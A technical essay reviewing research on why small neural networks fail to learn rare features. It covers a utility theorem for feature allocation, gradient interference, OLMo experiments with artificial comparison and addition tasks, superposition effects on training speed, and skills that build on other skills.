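$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

They prove that the lowest loss comes from keeping the $N$ features with the highest utility. For an encoder $U$ with perpendicular columns of length one, and with the best decoders, the loss is

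$$L(U) = \text{Tr}(M) - \text{Tr}(U^{\top} M U)$$

The matrix $M$ is the frequency-weighted sum of the tasks' covariance matrices. Its eigenvectors are the features, and each eigenvalue is the utility of the corresponding feature. A known theorem about eigenvalues implies that $N$ perpendicular directions capture the most total utility when they span the top $N$ eigenvectors, so no mixture of features captures more than the $N$ most useful features do.

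Take a common task with 80% of the examples and a rare one with 20%, each with three features:

| Strength of feature | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A network of width 2 keeps the common task's two strongest features and nothing from the rare task. Its loss is $0.20 + 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.40$. More training can't lower this loss, because the network is already making the best use of two dimensions. A network of width 4 adds the rare task's two strongest features, which lowers the loss to 0.10. It leaves out the common task's weakest feature because omitting that feature adds only 0.08 to the loss, while omitting the rare task's second-strongest feature would add 0.10.

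Complexity matters as well as frequency. If the rare task has the same total strength, 1.6, but divided equally among its three features, each feature has a utility of about 0.107. The width-4 network then keeps only two of them, so it misses a third of the rare task instead of a sixteenth.

Trained networks matched the theorem closely. With 32 tasks of one feature each, a network of width $N$ kept the $N$ most common tasks. In the main version, where each task has many features, the researchers extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million. Tasks the networks hadn't learned by step 100,000 showed no improvement.

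*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a collection of facts mixed into web text. The collection becomes worth learning only above a certain model size or share of the mixture. One suggested remedy for small models is to randomly discard part of the collection. If the collection's share of the mixture stays the same, each remaining fact appears more often, which makes it more useful to learn.

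### How training undoes a rare feature

The theorem describes where training ends, not how it gets there. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the regression model, the gradient for the common tasks depends only on the part of them that the encoder doesn't yet capture. If $\delta$ is the total utility of that missing part and $\mu_1$ is the highest utility of any common feature, Huang and colleagues show that

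$$\lVert G_{\text{common}} \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta}$$

In the example, an encoder that has only the strongest common feature is missing 0.48, so the limit is 1.24. With the two strongest, it is missing 0.08, and the limit falls to 0.51. With all three, both are zero, and the common task no longer changes the encoder. A wide network can reach this point and still have dimensions left over for rare tasks to use without disturbance.

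This limit alone doesn't explain forgetting, because the common tasks' gradient is also zero in a narrow network that has settled on its best features. The difference appears when a rare example pushes the network away from that state. Suppose the push rotates the encoder's least useful common direction by an angle $\theta$ toward a rare feature. If $\mu_N$ is the utility of that common direction, the loss changes by

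$$\Delta L = (\mu_N - \pi_r\lambda_r)\sin^2\theta$$

where $\pi_r\lambda_r$ is the rare feature's utility. At width 2, the least useful common feature has utility 0.40 and the strongest rare one has 0.20. The loss rises, so further training reverses the change. At width 3, the least useful common feature has utility 0.08, and the rare feature replaces it.

The researchers work out how fast the reversal happens for a single neuron and two tasks. Let $\theta$ measure how far the neuron has turned from the common task toward the rare one. Each common example turns it back by about $2\eta\theta$ when $\theta$ is small, so after $G$ common examples

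$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, the neuron keeps 37% of its turn toward the rare task after 50 common examples, 14% after 100 and almost nothing after 500. The next rare example turns it again, and the decay repeats. In a simulation with two neurons, each neuron specialized in a different task, and the model retained the rare one.

This is gradient interference, in which training on one task undoes what a network learned for another. It differs from feature interference, which overlapping directions cause, and a network could have either one without the other.

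To separate overwriting from a lack of examples, the team withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the task's total frequency stayed the same. In narrow networks, the rare feature appeared after each such batch and faded almost completely before the next. Wide networks kept enough of the feature between batches to build on it.

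The best evidence that overwriting itself matters comes from networks of intermediate width. A very narrow network would drop the rare feature anyway, so forgetting is just how training reaches the allocation in the theorem. But in a repeat of the test with tasks of varying complexity, medium-width networks learned the rare task when the gaps were short and failed when they were long. The theorem includes only total frequency, so it can't explain this difference.

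The linear setup leaves out features shared between tasks. Real skills often share features, so training on a common skill may strengthen a feature that a rare skill also needs. The setup also has no ReLU, so its network can't benefit from superposition.

### Tests in language models

Huang and colleagues tested whether real language models behave the same way by training five OLMo models, with nominal sizes of 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B parameters, on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks. They gave each of 100 random tokens a secret value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear in a row, followed by a label showing whether the first has the lower value. In the modular addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two tokens' values, minus 100 if that sum is 100 or more. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so a model could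 get those right only by learning the tokens' values.

Task examples appeared at frequencies from about one every ten batches to about a thousand per batch. Larger models learned rarer versions of both tasks. On modular addition, only the larger models answered unseen pairs correctly, and only when the task was fairly common.

With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes that had the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the comparison task. Larger models reached those losses with less data. At one example per batch, or about one in 4 million tokens, the smaller models deviated from this pattern one after another, and their task loss stopped improving. This agrees well with the evidence from public models, where size affects common skills much less than rare ones.

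In the comparison task, the main feature is a single direction in the residual stream that orders the 100 tokens by value. Replacing a token's position along this direction with another token's changed the answer as expected 96% of the time. In the addition task, the features are waves of different frequencies over the 100 values. Larger models formed the features of both tasks faster, and models with stronger features did better on unseen pairs.

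That result is less informative about rare features than it seems. The test across model sizes used ten examples of the comparison task per batch, a frequency at which size mainly affected how much data a model needed. For addition, it used the highest frequency in the study. The result shows that larger models form these features sooner, but not that small models lack them when the tasks are rare. The addition score also counts waves in every layer, and the 4M model has eight layers while the others have 16.

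The spacing of examples mattered in language models too. The researchers supplied either one comparison example in every batch or 10, 20, 50 or 100 at once at intervals of the same number of batches, which kept the total number of examples the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps led to a higher task loss. A shortage of capacity alone wouldn't produce this pattern.

The most direct test of interference used the first-layer MLP neurons with the largest gradients on the comparison task. At each step, the test compared these neurons' gradients on ordinary text with their gradients on the task. The cosine similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model. Training on ordinary text therefore moved the neurons along the task direction by widely varying amounts in the small model and hardly at all in the large one.

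These numbers support the account less directly than the spacing experiment does. A positive similarity means that an update on ordinary text slightly improves performance on the task, so an average of 0.10 isn't evidence of overwriting. The wide spread is more relevant, but random directions would produce a comparable one, with a typical similarity of about 0.07 at the 20M model's width of 192 and 0.02 at the 1B model's width of 2,048. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the gradients, so this test doesn't show whether updates for common tasks become weaker in larger models, as the theory predicts.

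*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) provides independent evidence from ordinary language modeling, without added tasks. It finds that when a model's progress slows, the gradients of different examples increasingly oppose each other, so improving on some examples makes the model worse on others. Larger models have more parameters with little of this conflict.

The OLMo runs lasted about 50,000 steps, roughly a third as long as Pythia's. The small models had plenty of text for their size, since 210 billion tokens is about 30,000 per parameter for the 4M model and 45 for the 4B model. But with one example of the rare task per batch, they trained on only about 50,000 examples of it. Their flat loss curves suggest that more examples wouldn't have helped. The million-step runs also suggest this, but they used only the regression model.

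All five models also had the same learning rate. Multiplied by width, as for the Pythia models earlier, it gives a maximum change in a neuron's input per step of 0.02 in the 4M model and 1.2 in the 4B model. The narrow models may therefore have learned more slowly for reasons unrelated to competition between tasks. But slower updates would also overwrite rare features more slowly, so it's hard to say which way this biases the results.

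### Superposition changes the speed of learning

Superposition may weaken the link between a feature's frequency and when a network learns it. In February 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained networks to reproduce 1,024 features, where the $i$th feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-a}$ and strength $i^{-b}$. With a dimension for every feature, the network learned common ones first and rare ones much later. In the middle of training, the loss fell as

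$$L \propto t^{-(a+2b-1)/a}$$

For $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0$, the exponent is 0.09, so training ten times as long reduces the loss by only 19%.

When the features were squeezed into fewer dimensions, the exponent was close to 1 for every combination of $a$ and $b$ tested, so training ten times as long reduced the loss by about 90%. The network learned all the features at a similar rate because each dimension carried a mixture of common and rare ones. After 1,000 units of training time, the network without superposition had learned about 400 features well and the rest hardly at all, while the network with superposition had learned something about all 1,024.

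Midway through training, a narrow network could be ahead of a wide one on rare features, but only temporarily. Its loss stopped falling at a higher level than the wide network's because it had too few dimensions to reproduce every feature accurately.

This seems to contradict the results of Huang and colleagues, whose narrow networks never learned the rare features at all. The results probably differ mainly because their encoder could learn which features to keep. Chen and colleagues compressed the features with a fixed random matrix, which gave every feature a direction of the same length, so the network couldn't drop the rare ones. Language models learn their own directions, and the trained toy networks of Guo and colleagues represented the most frequent features first. So rare features in a real model may not get this benefit until the model is wide enough to represent them.

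The networks being compared also differed in more than superposition. Only the compressed networks had a ReLU and an adjustable offset at the output, and the exponent was 1 only when both were present. The researchers don't yet know why it takes that value.

### Skills that depend on other skills

Frequency can't fully determine the order of learning if some skills build on others. In September 2026, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extended the idea of separate units to cover this. A network's next unit is the one with the highest priority among those whose prerequisites it already has:

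$$\omega_q = \frac{p_q}{\kappa_q}$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of examples that need unit $q$, and $\kappa_q$ measures how hard the unit is to learn given what the network has already learned. For example, learning to compute $x^8$ is hard from scratch but easy for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square three times.

On 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, the network learned the more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. Each task's loss dropped suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because the drops came at different times. When some tasks built on others, the order depended on how common the composite tasks were. If they were only slightly more common than the simpler tasks they built on, the network learned the simpler ones first. If they were five times as common, it usually learned the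 composite tasks first, apparently by a direct shortcut.

If this is right, a small model that keeps losing one rare feature will also fail at the skills that depend on it, even if the model has room for the feature and the skills.

Minniti and colleagues also tested a rare skill by training a small transformer to write numbers as English words. It learned from only 300 examples, few of which had zeros in the middle, like 3,002, and it got 62% of such numbers right. When they added training targets that spelled out the intermediate steps, a transformer of the same size got 89% right, so size hadn't limited the original model. They haven't tested the theory on natural language, where skills may develop more gradually.

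### Rare features and polysemantic neurons

Huang and colleagues' theorem is about dimensions, although they describe tasks as competing for neurons. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the loss unchanged, as in the original toy model of superposition, so the theory does not predict how many neurons are polysemantic.

The OLMo experiments don't fill this gap because the researchers didn't test what else the comparison-task neurons respond to. They measured features as directions or waves in the residual stream, and chose neurons by the size of their gradients on the task. A small model's task neurons might also handle common text, which would explain why ordinary training disturbs them. But a neuron used only for the task could also lose its function if common features took it over.

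Researchers could distinguish these cases with little extra work in the spacing experiment by recording which inputs activate the task neurons just after a group of rare examples and again just before the next. If common features take over the neurons in small models, the inputs that activate those neurons most strongly should shift from task examples to ordinary text during each gap. In large models, those inputs should stay the same.
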